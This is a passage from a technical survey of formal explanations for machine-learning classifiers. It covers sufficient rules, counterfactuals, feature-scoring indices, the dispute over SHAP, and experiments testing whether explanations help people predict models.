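A credulous reason guarantees a new class only if all other features stay the same. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) proposed explanations that also say which other features have to stay the same. They mention Amgoud and Cooper's axioms in one sentence, as complementary work, and do not dispute them.

A "conjunctive counterfactual explanation" has three parts: the features to change, an instance that supplies their new values, and a set of features to keep. The minimal sets of features to change are the same as in contrastive explanations, so the new element is the guarantee that the prediction changes whatever values the remaining features take.

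Jackie, for example, failed the college's exam, has applied before, has work experience and has a low grade average. Her only contrastive explanation is the exam. If she passed it, her record would be identical to Greg's, and {E = 1, W = 1} is one of Greg's minimal sufficient rules. The college can therefore tell Jackie that she will get in if she passes the exam and keeps her work experience, regardless of the other two features. Greg's other rule, {E = 1, F = 0}, gives an alternative condition: she passes the exam and has applied before.

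The method works the same way for any classifier. It finds a contrastive explanation and a changed instance, then computes a minimal sufficient rule for the changed instance. The paper proves that at least one such rule contains all the changed features, and its argument shows that every such rule does. If a sufficient rule for the changed instance left out a changed feature, we could restore that feature's old value without losing the new class, so the original change would not have been minimal.

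In Amgoud and Cooper's terms, the changed values are a credulous sufficient reason, and together with the values to keep they form a global sufficient reason. If no values need to be kept, the changed values are a sceptical reason. On the freezing day with a friend who likes reading, {hot} works without keeping any other value, while {skiing} works only if the day stays freezing.

The two papers differ on how to formalise the philosopher David Lewis's account of counterfactuals. Amgoud and Cooper accept any change below a chosen distance. Ignatiev and colleagues take all the closest instances with another class and join them with "or". For the same day, this gives "hot or skiing", which is the complete output of the fewest-features explainer written as one statement.

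Listing all the closest instances can be slow. Ignatiev and colleagues tried it on 3,755 predictions by boosted trees across 21 datasets, and 428 runs had not finished after five minutes. One finished run found 17,697 closest instances. Computing a conjunctive explanation always finished and took 2.1 seconds on average.

For the tree models, these explanations changed 2.0 features on average and kept 8.2, which left 58% of the features free. Some of these were free only because the models ignore them. Among the features the models use, 49% were free. The guarantee was weaker for small neural networks, where only 17% of the features were free and in 22% of cases the guarantee covered nothing beyond the changed instance. Choosing changed instances further from the boundary between classes raised the share of free features to 22% and reduced the share of such cases to 12%.

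Ignatiev and colleagues also compared their method with DiCE, a popular program that suggests individual changed instances. Their explanations changed no more features than DiCE's in 87% of cases for trees and 80% for networks. DiCE sometimes changed fewer because a minimal set of changes need not be the smallest. They then computed a minimal sufficient rule for each instance that DiCE suggested. For trees, 23% of these rules left out at least one feature that DiCE had changed, which the researchers count against combining the two methods. But the instance keeps its new class when such a feature returns to its old value, so the rule can remove unnecessary changes from DiCE's suggestion as well as guarantee that the remaining changes work.

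## Many valid rules for one decision

An instance can have several minimal sufficient rules, but a person who asks for a reason usually gets only one. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, illustrate the problem with a bank that approves a loan if the applicant

- is over 20 and wants the money for education,
- or has a credit score above 700,
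- or has more than 50,000 in the bank.

One applicant, aged 30, meets all three conditions and so has three minimal sufficient rules: {Age, Purpose}, {Credit} and {Bank}. (Rules in this section omit feature values.) If the bank shows only {Age, Purpose}, the applicant can't tell that the credit score alone would have been enough, or even that it mattered. Irreducibility and Coherence don't help the bank choose among the rules, because all three satisfy both axioms.

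### How many rules there are

*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) counts the minimal sufficient rules of decision trees, which are reputed to be easy to interpret. One tree had 482,185,073,664 such rules for a single image of a handwritten digit. The table gives medians for four of the paper's 90 datasets.

| Dataset | Minimal sufficient rules | Shortest rules | Contrastive explanations |
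|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 16 | 2 | 13 |
| Spambase | 15,712 | 4 | 50 |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 14,849,376 | 32 | 62 |
| Lending | 459,258,918,095,775 | 3 | 157 |

The numbers are so large because most rules combine a fixed core of conditions with others from a big pool. On Lending, the median rule has 16 conditions. Typically about eight conditions appear in every rule for an instance, while 226 appear in at least one.

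Keeping only the shortest rules usually leaves only a few, but Audemard and colleagues prove that one instance can have $2^{(n-1)/2}$ shortest rules under a tree with $n$ features and $n$ tests. With 41 features, that is more than a million rules.

They therefore summarise the rules by giving, for each literal, the share of rules that contain it. They can compute this share without listing the rules, by writing a formula whose solutions correspond one-to-one to the rules and counting those solutions. The median time was at most a second on all but three datasets.

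### Three ways to score features

Biradar and colleagues also turn the rules into a score for each feature. Let $M$ be the set of minimal sufficient rules of an instance, and $M_i$ the rules in $M$ that mention feature $i$. They define three indices:

$$\text{Holler-Packel: } |M_i| \qquad \text{Deegan-Packel: } \sum_{R \in M_i} \frac{1}{|R|} \qquad \text{Responsibility: } \max_{R \in M_i} \frac{1}{|R|}$$

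All three are 0 if no rule mentions the feature. The Holler-Packel index counts the rules that mention a feature, and the Deegan-Packel index gives shorter rules more weight. Both come from the study of voting power, where the features are voters and the rules are the smallest winning coalitions. The Responsibility index looks only at the shortest rule that mentions the feature. For the loan, the definitions give these scores:

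| Feature | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Purpose | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Credit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bank | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Holler-Packel index ranks all four features equally, while the other two put Credit and Bank first.

### The axioms behind each index

All three indices satisfy Symmetry, which means that reordering the features doesn't affect their scores, and Null Feature, which gives 0 to any feature that no rule mentions. They differ in two other respects:

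| Index | How scores grow | What fixes their size |
|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | Minimal Monotonicity | Scores add up to the total number of literals in all rules |
| Deegan-Packel | Minimal Monotonicity | Scores add up to the number of rules |
| Responsibility | Minimum Size Monotonicity | Unit Efficiency and Contraction |

Minimal Monotonicity compares a feature's scores in two decisions. If every rule for the first decision that mentions the feature is also a rule for the second, the feature's score must be at least as high in the second. A feature's score therefore depends only on the rules that mention it.

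Biradar and colleagues prove that each index is the only one that satisfies its axioms. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) contains an earlier version of the Holler-Packel proof. The argument also explains why the rankings differ for the loan. Suppose a bank's only rule is {Age, Purpose}. By Null Feature, Credit and Bank score 0, and by Symmetry, Age and Purpose score the same. If the scores must add up to the number of literals, which is two, Age and Purpose each get 1. If they must add up to the number of rules, which is one, each gets 1/2. By Minimal Monotonicity, both keep this score at the original bank, where this is still the only rule that contains either of them. The Holler-Packel index therefore ranks Age level with Credit, and the Deegan-Packel index doesn't, only because their scores must add up to different totals.

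For the Responsibility index, Unit Efficiency gives a score of 1 to a feature that forms a rule by itself. Contraction says that if several features are merged into one, the merged feature can score at most the sum of their scores. It scores exactly that sum if the original features form a rule that is a shortest rule for each of them. Merging Age and Purpose gives a feature with a score of 1, so each of them gets 1/2.

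The Responsibility and Deegan-Packel indices agree on the loan because each feature appears in only one rule. Suppose the bank also approves anyone over 20 who has a job or owns a home, and the applicant has both. Age now appears in three rules with two features each. Its Holler-Packel score rises to 3 and its Deegan-Packel score to 3/2, so both indices rank it above Credit. Its Responsibility score stays at 1/2, below Credit's 1, because under Minimum Size Monotonicity only the length of a feature's shortest rule counts.

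This axiom has an odd consequence in another of the paper's examples. A lender refuses an applicant, and the minimal sufficient rules are {Age, Bank} and {Age, Credit}. A different age alone would have changed the decision, but a different bank balance or credit score alone would not. The Responsibility index still gives all three features 1/2. The other two indices give Age twice the score of the others, which seems a better summary.

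Users might prefer scores that always add up to 1, like percentages. Biradar and colleagues prove that no index can do this and also satisfy Minimal Monotonicity, Symmetry and Null Feature. The loan example provides a short proof that doesn't need Symmetry. Credit must score 1 at a bank that looks only at credit scores, and Bank must score 1 at a bank that looks only at balances. At a bank that accepts either, Minimal Monotonicity keeps both scores at 1, so they add up to 2. Dividing each score by the total would make them add up to 1, but a feature's score would then fall whenever the bank added an unrelated way to qualify.

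### Classifiers that hide their bias

Biradar and colleagues tested the indices on a type of classifier that Slack and colleagues designed in 2020 to deceive LIME and SHAP. The classifier checks whether an input looks artificial, then decides realistic inputs by race or gender alone and artificial ones by harmless features. LIME and SHAP query it with many artificial inputs, so most of the decisions they receive are based on the harmless features. The table shows how often each method ranked the sensitive feature first.

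| Dataset and target of the attack | Attacked method | Responsibility | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas (race), LIME | 0% | 92.1% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Compas (race), SHAP | 41.6% | 94.6% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| German Credit (gender), LIME | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit (gender), SHAP | 0% | 93% | 87% | 87% |

SHAP's 41.6% comes from a single run. Over ten runs with different random seeds, its average was 24%.

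The Responsibility index looks best partly because it produces many ties. In the LIME attack on Compas, it also ranked one of the harmless features first for 60.1% of the records, so race must have shared first place with that feature for at least 52% of them. With the other two indices, the same harmless feature came first for only 15.7% of the records.

The experiment shows the advantage of exact rules over sampling, but it is little help in choosing among the three indices. Biradar and colleagues leave an empirical comparison of them to future work. Their method also has to list every minimal sufficient rule first, which is impossible for an instance with billions of such rules.

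### What scores leave out

Scores don't show which features work together. Suppose one lender approves applicants who have either a degree and a job or savings and a guarantor. Another approves those who have either a degree and savings or a job and a guarantor. For an applicant with all four, every feature appears in one rule of length two at both lenders, so each index gives the same scores for both lenders. But if the applicant loses the savings and the guarantor, the first lender still approves and the second refuses. The applicant could predict this from the rules but not from the scores.

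A single counterexample can also refute a rule, such as the claim that {Credit} guarantees approval, but no single applicant can refute the claim that Credit has a score of 1.

### Choosing one rule

The obvious choice is the shortest rule, but it is hard to find and may not be unique, since {Credit} and {Bank} are equally short. Another option is the rule with the widest coverage, which *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (2025) computes with logical solvers. *On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests* lets users supply reference instances and looks for a rule that covers as many of them as possible.

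*On Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2022) instead bases the choice on what the user wants, in one of four forms:

- a set of permitted features, which can exclude technical terms or things the user can't change;
- a logical condition that the rule must satisfy;
- a ranking of features into levels, where avoiding a feature on a more important level outweighs any number of features on lower ones;
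- a cost for each feature, where the best rule has the lowest total cost.

Feature costs can favour a longer rule. If Credit and Bank cost 3 each and Age and Purpose cost 1 each, {Age, Purpose} has the lowest total cost of the three loan rules. Restricting rules to permitted features also provides a test for discrimination. The decision is biased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense if every sufficient rule uses at least one protected feature.

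For random forests, which decide by a majority vote of many trees, the paper uses rules that guarantee the class in more than half of the trees taken separately. A single pass finds such a rule quickly, while finding a minimal sufficient rule for a forest is intractable. However, the rule found by the pass may contain superfluous literals, which violates Irreducibility. The pass can also respect any of the first three kinds of preference if the logical condition is easy to check. Minimising cost is NP-hard and needs a solver.

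In experiments on 22 datasets, assigning costs to features left far fewer rules to choose from. For forests that predict heart disease, an instance had 41.7 shortest rules on average, but only 1.3 or 1.4 rules with the lowest cost. The costs came from SHAP scores, the features' importance in the forest and how common the words in the features' names are. No users took part, and almost any costs that differ between features would break most ties, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer the rules that remain.

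### Rules that preserve confidence

Many classifiers also output a confidence with each prediction. For boosted trees with two classes, the sign of the trees' total score $S(x)$ determines the class. A standard formula converts the score into a confidence between 0 and 1, with 0.5 at the boundary between the classes. A sufficient rule guarantees the class but not the confidence, so a rule for a very confident prediction may also cover instances with a confidence close to 0.5.

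Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, measure this by the lowest confidence among all instances that match a rule. For the positive class, this corresponds to

$$\min_{x' :\, R \subseteq x'} S(x').$$

They then look for a minimal set of literals that keeps this minimum above a chosen threshold. The usual single pass still works because adding a literal leaves fewer matching instances and so can't lower the minimum. Each step now requires solving an optimisation problem instead of answering a yes-or-no question.

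The experiments generated explanations for 100 predictions of each class on four datasets. The table gives averages for the positive class, with the threshold set at 75% of the instance's own score.

| Dataset (features) | Confidence of the instance | Ordinary rule: guaranteed confidence | Ordinary rule: literals | Stricter rule: guaranteed confidence | Stricter rule: literals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
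| MAGIC (10) | 0.84 | 0.59 | 3.5 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| Adult (14) | 0.87 | 0.58 | 4.9 | 0.84 | 6.7 |
| Mushroom (22) | 0.99 | 0.62 | 3.3 | 0.99 | 8.0 |
| Spambase (57) | 0.92 | 0.52 | 13.3 | 0.89 | 19.1 |

Ordinary rules on Spambase guarantee little more than the class itself. Chagas and colleagues call the extra length modest compared with the total number of features, but the Mushroom rules become more than twice as long as the ordinary ones.

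The search found a rule of the same length with a higher guaranteed confidence for between 1% and 34% of instances, depending on the dataset and class. The true share may be larger, because a single pass finds only one of many possible rules. Confidence can therefore help choose between rules that are equivalent under the axioms.

At higher thresholds, the result may not be a minimal sufficient rule. For one person in the Adult data, the stricter rule consists of the ordinary rule's seven literals plus marital status. Marital status is not needed to guarantee the class, so the rule violates Irreducibility. It also fails the paper's definition, which requires a confidence-aware explanation to be an ordinary minimal sufficient rule. The definition should require minimality only for meeting the confidence threshold. The guaranteed confidence is the model's own, which may be high even when the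 model is wrong.

### The dispute over Shapley scores

SHAP also scores features, but it doesn't start from rules. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. If we fix an instance's features one at a time in random order, a feature's score is the average change in a value $v$ when we fix that feature. SHAP takes $v(S)$ to be the model's average output when the features in $S$ have the instance's values and the others vary.

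Létoffé and colleagues argue that these scores can be seriously misleading. One of their examples is a model with a numerical output:

| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the instance (1,1), $f_1 = 1$ guarantees an output of 1, so {f1 = 1} is the only minimal sufficient rule and $f_2$ is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75 with nothing fixed, 1 with $f_1$ fixed, 1.25 with $f_2$ fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Fixing $f_1$ raises the average by 0.25 if it is fixed first and lowers it by 0.25 if it is fixed second, so its SHAP score is 0. Fixing $f_2$ first adds 0.5 and fixing it second adds nothing, so its score is 0.25 even though it is irrelevant. Létoffé and colleagues give similar examples for classifiers and for continuous functions, and conclude that researchers should reassess the main findings of the many publications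 that rely on SHAP.

SHAP's critics quote a reply from He and Shaposhnik (2025) that SHAP has proved effective in practice and has contributed to discoveries published in leading journals. The critics rightly answer that popularity can't establish rigour. A better defence is that SHAP measures something different, namely how far each feature's value moves the output from its average. A score of 0 can therefore mean that upward and downward effects cancel. The requirement that a score be 0 exactly when no minimal sufficient rule mentions the feature is itself an axiom, which a SHAP user may not accept. The counterexamples do show that reading a SHAP score of 0 as "this feature didn't matter" is a mistake, and SHAP's perfect consistency doesn't prevent it. But they don't show how often the mistake would matter for real models.

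Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley value but setting $v(S)$ to 1 if the instance's values on $S$ form a sufficient rule, and to 0 otherwise. In their example, $f_1$ then scores 1 and $f_2$ scores 0. For the loan, Age completes a sufficient rule only if Purpose comes first and Age second, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders. Age and Purpose therefore score 1/12 each, and Credit and Bank score 5/12 each. The Deegan-Packel index ranks the features the same way, but with a much smaller gap between the two pairs.

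For this choice of $v$, the Shapley value can be calculated from the minimal sufficient rules alone, because a set is sufficient exactly when it contains one of them. Biradar and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that the calculation also needs the values of other sets. The corrected scores always add up to 1, so by the impossibility result they must violate Minimal Monotonicity. For example, Credit gets a score of 1 at a bank that looks only at credit scores but 5/12 here, although {Credit} is the only rule that mentions it at both banks.

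Létoffé and colleagues compared the corrected scores with SHAP on 11 datasets, measuring how well the two rankings agreed on their top features on a scale from 0 to 1. The average agreement was 0.84 on the iris flower data, 0.37 on Adult and 0 on images of digits. They report "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for iris. Low agreement also doesn't show which ranking is better. Their program tested sufficiency only on a sample, so the corrected scores can be wrong about relevance too.

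## Experiments with people

None of the axioms involves the person reading the explanation. To find out whether an explanation helps readers, researchers usually show people some of a model's outputs, with or without explanations, and ask them to predict the model's output on new inputs. Most of the experiments below predate 2025.

### Students and anchors

In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Two tasks used records about income (the Adult data) and reoffending. Each student looked through ten predictions and guessed the model's output for ten other people. The student guessed ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing a second. Students who got LIME explanations for one dataset got anchors for the other. Two shorter tasks used a model that answers questions about a photograph. Students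 had to answer only when they were very confident, and otherwise choose "I don't know".

| Task and number of explanations | Questions answered: LIME / anchors | Correct among those answered: LIME / anchors | Correct among all questions: LIME / anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 89.2% / 43.1% | 68.3% / 100% | 61% / 43% |
| Income, two | 78.5% / 62.3% | 89.9% / 87.4% | 71% / 54% |
| Reoffending, one | 55.4% / 24.6% | 98.1% / 97.8% | 54% / 24% |
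| Reoffending, two | 63.1% / 45.4% | 72.9% / 95.8% | 46% / 43% |
| First photograph, one | 71.5% / 31.9% | 57.5% / 93.0% | 41% / 30% |
| Second photograph, one | 54.2% / 27.3% | 76.3% / 98.9% | 41% / 27% |

The last column is the product of the other two, so it is approximate. Ribeiro and colleagues emphasise the middle column, where anchors do much better overall. Students with anchors also answered faster in all six comparisons, for example in 13 seconds instead of 28.5 after one explanation about income, but students with LIME got more questions right in total every time. After one anchor about reoffending, students got only about 24% of all questions right, compared with about 53% before they had seen any explanation. They seem to have learned from the anchor when not to answer, which is useful if mistakes are serious and less useful otherwise.

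The study bears on Validity and on sufficiency as a rate, but it can provide little evidence about sufficiency over the whole feature space. Students predicted outputs for real records, so the exceptions that solvers later found to most of Anchors' rules for Adult would rarely matter.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, got a less favourable result. They tested whether five explanation methods, including Anchors and LIME, helped people predict a model's behaviour on text and tables, and found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped with tables, and a method that uses prototypes helped people predict the effect of changing an input. Anchors showed no clear benefit. In *Beyond Attribution* (2024), which tested rules about images, people who saw anchors made of recognisable concepts did better than people who saw importance scores, by 8.1% in precision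 and 3.0% in coverage. The evidence that precise rules help people predict a model is therefore mixed, perhaps partly because the studies define success differently.

### Length and superfluous conditions

Irreducibility forbids superfluous conditions, and the usual argument for short rules is that people understand them better. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) calls this a "widely held belief". *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller for the view that explanations with more than nine features are probably too large. But Miller's limit concerns how many items people can hold in working memory. One item can be a complex chunk of information, and somebody who has the rule on a screen doesn't need to memorise it.

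Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested length directly. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who passed practice questions and didn't take implausibly long over an answer. Participants used lists of if-then rules, which stayed on the screen, to answer questions about which meals or medicines would suit an invented alien. The experiments on length had 59 participants for meals and 69 for medicines. In these experiments, the lists had two, five or ten lines, and each line had two or five terms in its "then" part.

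Correct answers took eight or nine seconds longer with ten lines than with two, or about a second per extra line. The text reports this effect as significant only for meals, but by the paper's own figures and correction for multiple tests, it is significant only for medicines. The number of lines had no clear effect on accuracy, but longer lines may have reduced it. Going from two terms to five lowered the estimated odds of a correct answer by about a third in both settings, though neither result is significant after the correction. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018) similarly found that longer explanations took more time and satisfied people less, with little effect on accuracy.

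New concepts slowed people down more than extra lines did. Each additional concept added about six seconds. People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept was named and defined separately than when its conditions were written out where they were needed. None of the axioms distinguishes a condition that the reader already understands from one that needs a definition.

These results support keeping explanations short to save time, but are only indirect evidence for Irreducibility. Lage and colleagues varied the number of rules and the length of their conclusions, not the number of conditions in one rule, and they didn't compare necessary conditions with superfluous ones. They also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions and told participants to put accuracy before speed. Both choices make it harder to detect an effect on accuracy.

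Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) came closer to testing the axiom in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*. They gave people explanations derived from a logic program, so each explanation followed exactly from the rules that defined the class. The program was written by hand, not learned from data. Participants studied two examples each of a scented flower, a tolerant mushroom and a slow-growing cactus, with explanations, and then classified six new specimens of each kind without help.

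In the paper's simplified flower example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, lives in water or mud, and has a head larger than its leaves. The four groups saw different versions of such explanations:

- The default version listed every condition, such as "spiky leaves, lives in water, larger head".
- The removal version left out conditions that made no difference among the specimens in the study. If all the flowers had spiky leaves, it didn't mention them.
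- The clustering version joined values with the same effect, giving "water or mud" instead of "water".
- The last version did both.

Clustering improved accuracy over the default version by about 0.9 standard deviations, judging from the reported test. Removal alone had no significant effect on accuracy or speed. People who saw explanations with both changes were more accurate than the default group and faster than both the default and clustering-only groups. No version significantly changed how confident people were.

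The accuracy result is fragile. The paper reports 99 participants, but its groups add up to 97, with 19 in the default group, 19 with clustering, 15 with removal and 44 with both. The overall test only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and the p-value of 0.009 for clustering would rise to about 0.05 after a standard correction for pairwise comparisons among four groups.

The removal version also gives up sufficiency, a loss the experiment couldn't detect. "Lives in water, larger head" is a sample rule for the flowers in the study, but it isn't sufficient, because a flower without spiky leaves could match it and have no scent. The test contained no such flower, so the experiment bears on the sample version of Irreducibility and doesn't show how people would do when a flower is an exception to a shortened rule.

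Clustering is closer to the demand for wide coverage than to the demand for brevity. "Water or mud" covers more flowers than "water", much as "over 18" covers more voters than "over 65". If the result holds up, it favours explanations that show how far a reason extends. But "water or mud" isn't a literal, so the axioms for sets of literals don't allow it as part of an explanation.

### Rules compared with counterfactuals

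In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) compared counterfactuals with explanations that use "because". They showed 127 people an app that predicts whether somebody is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. One group read what would have changed each verdict, for example that drinking 3 units instead of 5 would have kept John under the limit. A second group read "John is over the limit because he drank 5 units", and a third read only the app's verdict. Everybody judged 40 cases with feedback and then 40 new ones without it.

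| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| "Because" | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Verdict only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Accuracy differed significantly only between the first and last groups. People trusted the counterfactuals much more than the other kind of explanation, by 0.88 standard deviations, even though the 2.2-percentage-point difference in accuracy between the two was not significant.

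The counterfactuals satisfy Weak Validity because making the change does change the verdict. The "because" statements are not sufficient rules, since a heavier person could drink five units and stay under the limit. A sufficient rule would also have to mention whichever of weight, sex, drinking time and a full stomach were needed to guarantee the verdict. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people learn more from counterfactuals than from sufficient rules. The type of feature did matter, although the axioms treat all these features alike. Between the two phases, participants got better at judging the effects of sex and a full stomach, but not those of weight, units or time.

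By the hitting-set theorem, a full list of an instance's minimal sufficient rules determines its contrastive explanations. People may still find it hard to derive the second from the first. In the length experiments of Lage and colleagues, participants could see the complete rules, but they took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about whether a change would affect the result than questions asking for a recommendation. The odds of a correct answer were also four to five times lower. Two logically equivalent explanations can thus differ greatly in what people are able to work out from them.

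The kind of explanation people prefer depends on what they are trying to do. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, asked 17 people about explanations for a smart home controlled by rules. Participants preferred causal explanations when short of time and counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem. Festor, Birbil and Faisal (2026) found that people understood a model better from counterfactuals that gave an interval of values than from ones that gave a single value. An interval shows how far people can rely on the advice, which is also the purpose of the guarantees that Ignatiev and colleagues attach to counterfactuals.

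### Exceptions and contradictions

A reader who treats a mostly correct rule as exact will be wrong about its exceptions. The study of Anchors gives some indirect evidence on whether this happens. After seeing two anchors for the income data, students got 12.6% of their answers wrong, more than the 5% of exceptions that an anchor's threshold allows. An average anchor for the income and reoffending data matched between 1% and 11% of records, but after seeing one anchor, students answered 43% of the income questions and 25% of the reoffending questions. Unless the anchors they saw were unusually broad, they were often answering about people the rule didn't match. They may have relied on predictions they had seen earlier, so this doesn't prove that they over-generalised the rule.

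Clearer evidence of over-generalisation comes from research on other kinds of explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people four types of explanation for predictions about disease, all of them true of the model. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it gave enough information to confirm or reject, and another that it did not, for which the right answer was always "cannot infer".

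Feature importance scores and charts of the model's decisions were easiest to understand: 68% and 85% of people, respectively, judged the first statement correctly. They were also among the most misleading, because people drew conclusions from them that didn't follow. People shown counterfactuals did best on the second statement, but only 39% realised that a suggested change doesn't show how important the changed features are. People who over-interpreted an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

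None of the four types was a sufficient rule or an anchor, but rules probably have the same problem. Someone who reads that Susan got in because she passed the exam could easily conclude that her grades made no difference. An experiment could test this by giving people a rule with known exceptions, telling only half of them its precision, and asking them all about the exceptions.

Coherence has even less support from experiments with people, because none of these studies gave participants rules that contradict one another. They therefore don't show whether people would notice that {milk = 1} for mammals and {feathers = 1} for birds conflict for an animal with both features, or whether noticing would make them trust the explanations less. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest alerting users when two anchors conflict and perhaps raising the precision threshold, but they didn't test either idea.

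### Whether axioms can replace user studies

The best argument for judging explanations without users is that users are easily persuaded. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments, each with 45 people who imagined having diabetes and got advice on their insulin dose from a program. Some saw rules, for example that the program advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30. Others saw similar past cases or no explanation.

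In the first experiment, rules helped people identify which factor had decided the advice, but did not help them predict the advice in new situations. People who saw rules thought they understood the program better than those who saw no explanation. Across all participants, however, this feeling did not correlate with how well they predicted the advice (r = −0.007). In the second experiment, the advice was wrong a third of the time. People followed it more often when it came with either kind of explanation, but their decisions were not significantly better. For rules, the effect on following advice was only just significant (p = 0.049), after the researchers excluded one participant whose data affected the result.

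Hase and Bansal also found that people's ratings of explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them, so asking users which explanation they like is a poor test. Axioms avoid this problem because a rule with an exception isn't sufficient, however convincing it sounds. A proof also covers every classifier, while results from 26 students apply only to the models and tasks they saw.

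An explanation that satisfies the axioms can still be misused. A rule can describe exactly why a program gave bad advice, and a patient may take it as a reason to follow that advice. The axioms also don't ensure that anyone understands the explanation. Amgoud and colleagues admit that the trivial explainer is useless to users despite the axioms it satisfies, and Dasgupta and colleagues leave human understanding out of their measures.

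Other researchers make similar concessions. Ignatiev and colleagues accept that interpretability is subjective and use succinctness in its place. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, write that exact explanations are "frequently too large to be practical". They cite psychological research finding that people can handle only four or five interacting variables, and add that the burden grows with the number of values per feature, since $k$ features with $c$ values each have $c^k$ combinations. By this standard, the antelope's explanation with 14 features is far too large for people to handle, and so are most consensus rules.

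User studies that measure people's predictions rather than their opinions can therefore test something the axioms leave out, but they are still rare. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, in which only 21% included any test with users and about 7% tested a specific property of the method. For sufficient rules, the obvious missing experiment is one in which researchers explain the same learned classifier to several groups, giving one group minimal sufficient rules, another anchors, and a third longer rules that never contradict each other. Every participant would then predict the classifier's output for the same new inputs, including some that are exceptions to the anchors.
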